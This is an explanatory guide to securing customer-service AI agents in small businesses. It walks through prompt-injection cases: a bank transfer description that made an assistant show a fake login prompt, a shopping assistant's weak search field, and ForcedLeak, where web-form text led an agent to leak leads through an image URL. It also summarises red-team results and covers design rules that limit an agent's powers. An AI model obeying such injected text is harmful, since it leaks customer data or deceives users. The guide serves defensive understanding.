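# Securing AI agents that handle customer data in small and medium businesses

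## What an AI agent in a small business can read, decide and do

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps with tools, as well as answering questions. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching orders, sending an email or issuing a refund. Small and medium businesses now connect agents to their inboxes, customer records and payment systems, usually without any security staff. An agent that handles customer email needs some control over data and money to be useful, and with that control, a mistake or a stranger who misleads the agent can harm the business or its customers.

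The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, notes that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Like the earlier definition, the brief's working definition depends on tool use: an agent is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf.

### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run on the same short cycle.

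1. A request arrives. For a customer-service agent this is usually a new email, and no employee has to press anything.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together the context: all the text the model has before it when it decides on the next step. The context holds the business's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the email itself.
3. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured text with the name of a tool and the values to run it with (search orders, number 48213).
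4. The harness runs the call. Often it does so through a connector, the link between an agent and another system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic introduced in 2024.
5. The result goes into the context as more text, and the model reads the whole again. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

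The model only writes text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions in the order system, using credentials the business has supplied. A fixed rule can block a proposed action before the software carries it out, which is why the Frontier Model Forum treats the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. In step 5, whatever a tool returns enters the same context as the business's own instructions, so a record the agent has just looked up can influence what it does next. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks, and a false statement in that memory can affect decisions long after the original source has gone.

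A chatbot, in the narrow sense, only gives answers. It may suggest how to word a refusal, but an employee sends it. A fixed automation takes actions by following steps that a person set in advance, such as forwarding a message to accounts if the subject line contains "invoice". An agent also takes actions, but the model chooses the steps as it works, so two similar emails may lead to different steps. *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a Cyber Readiness Institute guide for small firms, contrasts an assistant that answers a question about opening hours with an agent that detects a late shipment, emails an apology and offers a discount code.

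A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is an agent. It is an agent if the model chooses the next step and the software then carries it out without a person in between. If a language model only sorts incoming mail into five folders and fixed rules do everything after that, the product is an automation with a model inside it, and a misleading email can at worst end up in the wrong folder. But a website "chat assistant" that can look up orders and change delivery addresses is an agent.

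### One email in an invented furniture shop

A hypothetical online furniture shop has 15 employees and an AI agent that reads 200 customer emails a day, looks up orders among 40,000 customer records, sends replies and issues refunds. All figures are illustrative. A customer writes that a side table has arrived with a cracked leg, gives the order number, attaches a photo and asks for a full refund of $180.

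| What happens | Outside text that enters the context | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Sender name, subject line, body, photo | Nothing yet |
| The agent searches the orders | Delivery notes and gift messages the customer typed at checkout | Nothing |
| The agent opens the customer record | The customer's earlier emails | Nothing |
| The agent checks the courier's tracking page | The courier's status text | Nothing in the shop's systems, though the request itself reaches the courier's server |
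| The agent issues the refund | The payment provider's confirmation | Money leaves the shop's account |
| The agent replies to the customer | None | Text leaves the shop, with any data the agent puts in it |
| The agent adds a note to the record | None | The record, which the agent will read again next time |

Security people use the term untrusted content for text that someone outside the business can write or alter, wherever it is stored. The email qualifies. So does the delivery note in the order record, because a stranger typed it. This is easier to miss because the record comes from the shop's own database and looks internal. The agent's note in the last row can also contain untrusted content. If the agent copies a sentence from the email into it, the customer's words will look like the shop's own when the note is read a month later.

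The actions in the right-hand column also differ in how easily an employee can undo them. A wrong note takes a minute to correct. To recover a mistaken refund, the employee has to ask the customer for it, and nobody can recall an email that has given a stranger another customer's address. At the shop's email volume, an agent that goes wrong on one email in a thousand causes a bad outcome about every five days.

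### Three weaknesses that occur separately

Prompt injection is text in the context that makes the model follow instructions its author had no authority to give. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text. The Frontier Model Forum calls it direct when the person using the system types the instructions, and indirect when they are inside something the agent retrieves, such as a web page or a document. In the Forum's example, which is close to the shop's situation, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

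By this definition, whether a message is an injection depends on the sender's authority. A customer who asks for a refund is not injecting anything, because customers are allowed to ask. A customer who lies about a cracked leg is committing fraud, not injection, and the same lie would work on a human clerk. But if the email contains a line made to look like a notice from the shop's management, telling the agent that refunds for this address need no check, that is an injection, because the sender is trying to give an order that only the shop can give.

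An agent has overly broad access when it can use data or tools its task does not require. Any error, whatever its cause, can then affect more than it should. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can do harm while trying to fulfil a harmless request if it acts in a way the user did not intend.

Weak oversight means that nobody notices what the agent is doing, or nobody can stop it. A log does not help if no one reads it, and a nominal off switch does not help either. SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) reports a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, in which 56% of respondents did not know how long they would need to shut down an AI system during a security incident. The poll was not limited to small firms. A company of 15 has a shorter chain of command, but it may have only one person who knows the vendor's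 settings page, and no one who can stop the agent when that person is away.

Any of the three can turn up without the other two, as some illustrative mishaps at the shop show.

A shop's agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, but it can see only the order under discussion and reply only to the customer who wrote. An employee reads every sent message the same afternoon. A customer hides instructions in an email that make the agent promise a free replacement sofa. The employee spots the promise and withdraws it. The attack succeeds completely, but the only harm to the shop is an embarrassing phone call.

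Broad access can cause harm even when no outsider is involved. Suppose an employee asks the agent to tidy up duplicate customer records and watches it work. The agent has permission to delete records, although its ordinary job never required it. It treats people with the same surname and postcode as duplicates, and by the time the employee stops it, it has deleted the records of 600 real customers.

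*Weak oversight alone.* The agent may refund only the shop's own orders, to the original card and up to $50, which is all its task requires. The shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the agent's instructions or reviews its refunds. The agent pays six late claims a week at $40 each, and the accountant discovers after 13 weeks that these refunds total $3,120.

Fixing one of these would have done little about the others. A perfect defence against injection would not have saved the 600 records or the $3,120, and narrower permissions would not have revealed that the returns policy was out of date.

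They do compound when combined, though. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that achieves little against an agent with narrow tool permissions could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has wide access to files and stored credentials. The most harm an agent could do with its present access if it were fully hijacked is usually called its blast radius. For the shop's agent as first described, which can read all 40,000 records, email anyone and issue refunds without a cap, the blast radius covers most of the business. If nobody is monitoring the agent, an attacker also has time to do all of that harm.

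### Who controls what

No single party can fix all of these problems, and the Frontier Model Forum divides the work among model developers, deployers who serve agents to users, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services the agent interacts with, and users.

The model developer controls how the model handles conflicting instructions in its context. Some developers train their models to rank the operator's standing instructions above anything a stranger writes. This makes the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions but cannot rule it out, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. The shop can influence this only by choosing a product with a better model.

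The software vendor, who is the deployer in the Forum's terms and often the harness provider too, decides which tools exist and which settings a customer sees. The Forum expects deployers to draw on established controls, such as running the agent in a closed-off environment, giving it only the access its task needs, watching for unusual behaviour, checking its inputs and outputs, and keeping logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident. Third parties, which have a smaller role, may be able to recognise the limits of an agent's authority. For example, a payment provider could refuse refunds above a certain sum.

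The business decides which tools and data to connect to its agent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the potential damage from a failure grows directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. The Forum represents companies that build models, and they benefit from leaving permissions to the customer. Its point still holds, because the vendor cannot know, for example, that a shop's agent does not need the supplier contracts. Permissions are also more dependable to control than the agent's behaviour. The Forum observes that the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while access to tools and data can be limited with conventional fixed controls. With those limits in place, even a cleverly worded email cannot make the agent use a tool it does not have.

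For a business that only buys off-the-shelf products, these decisions remain:

- which mailboxes, records and accounts to connect, and whether the agent works under its own login or the owner's;
- which tools to switch on, and with what limits;
- which actions should wait for an employee;
- who reads the log, and who can switch the agent off on a Saturday;
- whether to buy the product at all if it offers no such settings.

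MCP connectors often help with the first two. The standard provides for users to allow or block particular tools for each task, and to grant one-time access to sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the protocol alone guarantees little, because the security of these controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

A buyer can also easily become a deployer without noticing. If the shop's owner uses a few ready-made connectors to link a general-purpose model to the inbox and the payment account, there is no longer a vendor in between. The owner is now the deployer and is responsible for the established controls listed above.

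### How far use runs ahead of rules

The title of the insurer Nationwide's announcement, *Businesses Are Using AI Faster Than They Are Managing Its Risks* (2026), is also the main finding of the survey it describes. Edelman Intelligence surveyed owners of small and mid-market companies online over about two weeks in July 2026. In the figures published by the business site Under30CEO, about 60% said their staff use public AI tools at work, and 36% had a written policy on AI use. Only 27% had rules on what data staff may enter, and 25% checked the output before acting on it. 35% believed that staff were using unauthorised tools.

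Under30CEO does not give the number of respondents to the 2026 survey. For an earlier edition of the survey, Nationwide (2024) polled 400 owners of small businesses (up to 50 employees and under $10 million in revenue) and 400 owners of mid-market businesses. The 2026 sample may differ.

The two headline percentages give only a range for the share of companies where staff use the tools without a policy. The share is lowest, at about 24%, if staff use the tools at every company that has a policy. It could be close to 60% if they use them at fewer of those companies.

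Other surveys also found that AI use was more common than rules governing it, though their figures differ widely. Goldman Sachs questioned 2,473 alumni of its own programme for small-business owners in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI and that about 74% of those users had no formal policy for employees. Hinton's *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber* (2026) describes a survey for the insurer Travelers of 1,202 people who buy insurance for US businesses of all sizes. In that survey, 89% described day-to-day AI use and 59% had formal practices to govern it. The higher share with rules may reflect the larger companies in the sample, or only the looser wording, since a "practice" need not be a written policy. Nationwide and Travelers both sell cyber insurance and gain from public worry, but Goldman Sachs has less of a stake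 and its respondents reported the fewest rules.

Estimates of how many small firms use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed. Alumni of a business programme are probably keener on AI than most. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, puts the share of US businesses that had used AI in the past two weeks at 19.8%, with 19.0% among those with fewer than five employees and 37.3% among those with 250 or more. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) gives an older but official figure from the Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey, in which nearly 40% of small firms in the 2024 round used AI or planned to. That figure is higher partly because it includes plans, whereas LendingTree counts only use within a two-week window.

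Most of this concerns employees who paste text into chatbots. That leaks customer data, but a policy about pasting does not change the permissions of an agent that can issue refunds. Figures on agents are scarcer and lower. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 6% of the small-business workers who use AI said they automate workflows with minimal human involvement, in a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of AI-using owners said they use agentic AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). But 54% said they use AI features inside software they already have, a category whose examples include QuickBooks AI Agents. Some of those owners may well be running an agent without having said that they use agentic AI.

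## Prompt injection and why filters do not end it

An owner who links an agent to the business inbox takes on the risk of prompt injection, even if the agent seems like an ordinary software feature. Vendors mostly respond with better-trained models and input filters, which inspect text before the model acts on it and block whatever looks like an attack. These defences improved a great deal during 2026, and the best models now resist nearly every attack in some tests. Whether a small firm still needs to limit what its agent can do depends on how many times an attacker can try and how much harm one successful attack could do.

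### What counts as an injection

Prompt injection by customer email falls between direct injection, which the user types, and indirect injection, which is hidden in something the agent retrieves. Testers usually count it as indirect because, although the customer writes to the shop, the agent receives the message as material to process. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives a similar example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening system to approve it. The distinction matters when reading a vendor's test results, because models tend to score better against direct attacks.

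Jailbreaking often uses similar wording to prompt injection, but for a different purpose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the model designer's rules, usually to obtain harmful content. In an injection, someone else turns the system against its user. A visitor who persuades a shop's chat agent to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. If the visitor gets it to grant a staff discount by posing as the manager, that is direct injection, because only the shop can authorise the discount.

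An injection filter does not prevent the agent's own mistakes. If the agent swaps two digits and refunds order 48231 instead of 48213, the filter cannot help, because the email contained no unauthorised instruction to detect.

An injection can also happen without an attacker. Suppose a customer forwards the shop a sofa maker's newsletter that asks readers to reply with their full address to receive a catalogue. If the agent sends the customer's address to the sofa maker, it has followed an instruction from someone with no authority over the shop. The newsletter's author meant no harm, but an attacker could exploit the same failure.

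### The "inherently confusable deputy"

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form into its query, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. Parameterised queries completely prevent this. The program sets the command in advance and leaves a slot for the surname, and the database treats anything in that slot as data.

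David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that language models have no slot that keeps data separate from instructions. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. The shop's instructions and a stranger's email are both part of that text. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but the underlying technology does not enforce the distinction.

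In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known repair removes the risk. The practical advice is therefore to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to put fixed safeguards around those tools, outside the model. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

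The NCSC's argument, which is based on how models work, shows that a model cannot be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but only tests can show how often it fails. A human clerk also reads both the manager's instructions and letters from strangers, and most clerks do not obey the letters.

### From one stream of text to a limit on damage

The case for limiting an agent's powers runs as follows.

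1. The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text.
2. Training and filters reduce the share of injections that succeed, but not to zero.
3. Attackers can try again and change their approach.
4. So a business has to limit what a successful injection can do.

The conclusion also assumes that a single successful injection could do more damage than the business is willing to accept. That is usually false for software that only sorts mail into folders, so its owner has little to do in response. It is true for the shop's agent as first described, because that agent can email anyone and issue refunds without a cap.

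Few people dispute the point about a single stream. The claims about defences and about persistent attackers are open to testing.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated methods. The team used attackers that adapted. For the automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, scored how well it worked, and used the score to improve it over many rounds. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Success rates against most of the defences rose above 90%.

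Several of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, known attacks succeeded against these defences as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The adaptive attack also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%.

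The same study tested four filters of the kind a small firm might buy or find built into a product. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks read like routine company notices. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many more harmless messages. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either.

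A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON raises an alarm. The attack still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could write text that had different effects in the two runs.

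These attackers had the advantage of large computing budgets, and when they attacked filters, they received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails the shop learns only whether a reply or a refund comes back. But the human contestants also had limited feedback, and they did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively broke every one, while the search broke 69%.

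### How well the newest models resist

Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the company's Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's software. However, OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

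The best evidence for this optimism comes from an outside benchmark. The security company Gray Swan builds it from attacks made in public contests, choosing those that work on many different models. In one contest, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes, describe the results in a paper. The version of the benchmark in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

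Fable 5.1 followed the hidden instruction in 0.1% of single attempts. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.0% of the time in scenarios where the model worked through tools, the nearest equivalent to the shop's agent. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with its rivals', but Gray Swan ran the tests, and Claude ran without its dedicated injection filters.

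TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content. The gap persisted in the next generation. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives Sol's scores as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email. These are robustness scores, not success rates after a set number of attempts, so they cannot be ranked against Gray Swan's figures.

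Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks can also make it look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this, citing Nasr and colleagues, and therefore also publishes tests with adaptive attackers. The results for Fable 5.1 vary greatly with the attacker and the setting.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Successful attempts without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
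| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks from earlier contests | 0.1% | Not part of the test |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | A program that had practised on the same scenarios | 9.26% (31 scenarios broken) | 2.05% (18 broken) |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | A stronger version of that program | 56.87% (38 broken) | 12.80% (36 broken) |
| Controlling a computer screen, 14 scenarios | A program that had practised on the same scenarios | 0.07% (2 broken) | 0.07% (2 broken) |
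| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks first developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% (10 broken) | 0% (with a second filter on the agent's actions) |

When a safety filter detects possible hacking content, Anthropic's service passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding rows, every success by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Opus 4.8 already had a weaker record. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker got through on 7.03% of coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. A buyer who pays for the newest model may therefore get an older one for some requests. Furniture emails seldom resemble hacking, but an attacker could in principle write one that does.

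Opus 5's results show most clearly why a low attack success rate shouldn't be treated as permanent. The earlier coding attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against it. When Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the rate on the same 40 scenarios rose to 90.93%. The fallback model accounts for some of those successes, though Anthropic confirms that others were against Opus 5 itself. Opus 5's score on the fixed benchmark also rose, from the 2.0% after 15 attempts that The Decoder reported in the summer to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios.

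Anthropic describes the stronger coding test as a stress test that unrealistically favours the attacker. That is fair, because a stranger who emails a furniture shop cannot practise on a copy of its agent unless the shop uses a popular product that anyone can subscribe to. With the newest models, any single injection attempt through customer email is unlikely to succeed. This change since 2025 weakens the case for alarm, but it does not settle how likely an attacker is to succeed over many attempts.

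### A thousand attempts at 0.1%

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The published 0.1% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 is rounded. Gray Swan counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-6 Sol's score against indirect injection leaves a failure rate of 2.87%. If that rate applies to each attempt, an attacker needs 24 attempts for about the same chance.

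The calculation counts only attacks, and most of the roughly 73,000 emails the shop receives each year are not attacks. If one in 1,000 contained an injection (an illustrative figure), the shop would face 73 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.1% per attack, the chance of at least one success in the year would be about 7%.

The test results contradict the assumption that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In the coding test where 9.26% of attempts succeeded, the attacker had 200 tries at each scenario. Under that assumption, almost no scenario would have survived, yet nine of the 40 did. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a February 2026 screen-control test. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts would be about 79%. In the test, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%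 without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some set-ups are sturdier than others, so the formula overstates the danger to a sturdy one and understates it for a weak one. The shop's owner has no easy way to know which kind the shop has.

However, an attacker who sees which emails get a useful reply can improve the next one, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

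A single attack can also hit many businesses at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If the text works on the model inside a popular customer-service product, it will probably work at many of the shops that use it. The average risk per shop may be tiny, but after a long quiet period, many shops would suffer losses in the same week.

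Detection can stop a series of attempts early. An attacker who sent 1,000 emails in five days would double the shop's usual email volume, and an employee would probably notice. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning, but only if somebody reads the log.

The 63% figure shows why a rate that looks negligible in a vendor's announcement can still matter over a year of open email, though it is not a forecast for any particular shop. Fable 5.1 withstood all 1,100 attempts in the browser test with filters switched on, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts), the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

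### A two-cent transfer and an unguarded search box

Blue41, a security company, tested the AI assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a tester sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked an ordinary question about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description along with the other records, followed the instructions, and showed the customer a false request to log in again. The request was far more convincing than a phishing email because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

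Bunq's existing filters missed the text because it looked like normal transaction data on its own and became harmful only when the assistant read it while answering a question. The bank and Blue41 discussed giving the assistant fewer text fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers and monitoring it for unusual output. They then confirmed that the measures Bunq adopted had fixed the vulnerability.

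The gift message at the furniture shop's checkout works much like the transfer description. A stranger can fill it in at little cost, and the agent may read it weeks later while answering somebody else's question about the order. The attack also didn't require the agent to be able to move money, since an agent that can only write text can still deceive the person who reads it.

In the other case, the strength of the filtering depended on how a user reached the assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports on Rein Security's research on the shopping assistant of an unnamed large retailer. The main chat window had a filter that kept conversations to shopping. The app's search field also led to the assistant, but with weaker filtering, and a product-comparison feature could bring in text from outside websites. The researchers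 used the same app as any shopper and say they combined these openings to obtain the assistant's internal instructions and eventually run their own code in its backend environment.

Rein Security reported the problem on 13 March 2026 and said the retailer had not fixed it by 16 July. Rein Security also argues that filtering a model's input and output is not enough, and that businesses should watch what an agent does. Outsiders cannot check the details because the retailer is anonymous, but a small business could easily have the same basic fault. A shop might buy a filter for incoming email and forget that delivery notes, attachments and courier pages reach the same model by other routes.

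Both accounts come from security companies describing their own tests. They show that such attacks were possible in widely used products, but not how often criminals attempt them against small firms.

### What filters and a better model are worth

A better model is probably the easiest improvement for a firm of 15 people, since it takes no staff time to run. The difference between 1.0% and 24% or more after 15 attempts is large. Most small firms choose a product rather than a model, so the owner has to ask the vendor which model reads the email and which one takes over when the first is unavailable or declines a request.

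Filters are also worth having. In both coding tests, Anthropic's injection filters cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, although they made no difference in the screen-control test. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, but still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some crude or opportunistic attacks. A small shop will probably face mostly attacks of that kind. The drawback is false alarms. If a filter wrongly held back 2% of the furniture shop's mail (an illustrative rate), four genuine customers a day would wait until an employee had looked at their messages.

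When comparing products, the owner should ask whether the filter checks everything the agent reads, including tool results, or only the customer's message. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection and prefer vendors who can explain how their product reduces it.

A clean test report needs similar care, because the agent may have resisted the attacks, or the attacks may never have reached its weak point. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *GreyZone*, a benchmark for the automated services that attack agents to find their weaknesses. It has 46 scenarios in 10 real open-source applications, including an email assistant and an online shop. In one shop scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review and tries to make a buyer's agent email out the customer's order details. A separate program then checks the outgoing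 mail for real customer data, because an agent may claim to have leaked something when it has not. The benchmark grades testing services, so it gives no success rate for Claude, GPT or Gemini, and its first two case studies, both with a service called Promptfoo, are preliminary. A vendor that reports a clean result should be able to tell a buyer which entry points the test covered.

The remaining risk depends on how much damage a successful attack can do. Suppose the furniture shop faces 100 injection attempts a year and its model and filter let through 0.1% of them, or one every ten years on average. If the worst result is a wrongful refund of $180, the expected loss is $18 a year, which the owner needn't worry about. If the worst result is a leak of all 40,000 customer records that costs the shop $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, and a single leak could endanger the business.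 A better filter reduces the number of successful attacks until attackers find a way around it. Capping refunds, restricting whom the agent can email, or having a separate model without tools read strangers' messages first can reduce the loss from each successful attack, however it is worded.

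## Which data, inputs and powers one agent should combine

Before connecting anything, a business can limit the damage from a successful injection by checking which data, inputs and powers a single agent would combine. Two published rules provide a test for this that requires little more than a list of the agent's tools. Both assume that injections will sometimes succeed.

### The lethal trifecta

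The older rule comes from the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, through any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- an outbound channel, meaning a way to communicate externally that someone could use to steal the data.

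An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails.

The outbound channel is the hardest to spot, because a web address can carry data. Suppose an agent's answer includes an image whose web address ends in a customer's email address. To display the image, the software requests it from a server, and whoever runs that server can read the email address in the log. Willison therefore treats any tool as an outbound channel if it can make a web request, load an image or even offer a link to click.

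One connector can supply all three conditions. In Willison's example, a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub could read public reports that anyone can file, access private code and publish changes. A furniture shop's inbox connector with permission to send is similar, since strangers can write to the inbox, it holds customers' private correspondence, and the agent can email anyone.

Willison collected dozens of such flaws in well-known products and found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. But no vendor can make that fix for an owner who combines connectors from several companies.

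### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

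Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a customer record or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties without starting a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the business needs "another reliable means of validation".

Both rules have the same condition on untrusted content, but Meta's other two properties are wider. Property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and property C covers changes of state as well as outbound communication. Every agent that meets Willison's three conditions therefore has all three of Meta's properties, but the reverse is not always true. Meta's rule is wider because it addresses the most serious consequences of injection in general, while Willison's addresses only data theft.

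Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, whereas Meta accepts all three properties under supervision. Meta also lets an agent change which of these properties it has during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

### Four designs for the furniture shop

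The shop could give its agent much less power than the version that answers emails and pays refunds by itself. The table applies both rules to that version and to three versions with less power.

| Design | What it reads | What it can do without an employee | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search assistant for staff | Orders and customer records | Show an answer on an employee's screen | Passes if answers contain no outside images or links | Passes as AB, on the same condition |
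| Email sorter without tools | One email at a time | Choose one of five folders | Passes, because it has no outbound channel | Passes if a wrong folder does no serious harm |
| Reply drafter | The email, the order and the customer record | Save a draft | Passes if drafts contain no outside images or links | Passes as AB if an employee checks every draft before sending it |
| Full refund agent | All email and 40,000 customer records | Send replies, issue refunds, edit records | Fails | Fails unless a person or another reliable check controls its actions |

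The search assistant also reads untrusted content, in delivery notes and gift messages, so it meets Meta's rule only because it has no outbound channel. Instructions injected into a gift message could still make it show an employee a false warning, as happened to the customer in the Bunq test. The rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta considers a less serious outcome.

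Strictly speaking, the sorter is an automation with a model inside it. It might still fail a literal reading of the Rule of Two, because an email contains private data and moving it to a folder changes state. Failing it would be unreasonable if the worst outcome is a complaint filed under "deliveries", but right if the shop's software automatically paid every claim in the "approved refunds" folder, because the model's choice of that folder would then trigger a payment.

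Meta's example of an email assistant closely matches the drafter. Meta classes the assistant as AB if it sends new emails only to trusted recipients or only after a person has validated the draft. The shop can't rely on trusted recipients, because its replies go to the same strangers who might have written the injection. If an injected email makes the agent put another customer's address in the draft, sending the reply gives that address to the attacker. The employee therefore has to check whose data the draft contains, as well as whether it answers the question.

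### ForcedLeak: a web form, a customer database and an image

Many companies store customer records in Salesforce, which also offers a platform for AI agents called Agentforce. In July 2025 the security company Noma found that a stranger could make Agentforce leak those records. Noma's report, which the forum user Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, describes the attack step by step.

1. The attacker fills in a Web-to-Lead form, a public form that puts enquiries straight into a company's customer database. The name, company and email fields hold 40 to 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, which leaves plenty of room for instructions.
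2. An employee asks Agentforce to check the new enquiry, answer its questions and draft a reply.
3. Agentforce reads the description and follows the instructions in it. They ask for the email addresses of the company's other sales leads, and for an image whose web address contains them.
4. Agentforce looks up the email addresses and puts the image in its answer.
5. The employee's software requests the image, and the attacker's server records the email addresses.

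Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, described the attack as a typical lethal trifecta. The web form let in untrusted content, the database held private data, and the image served as the outbound channel. Salesforce had tried to close that channel by allowing its software to load images only from a list of domains, but one of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

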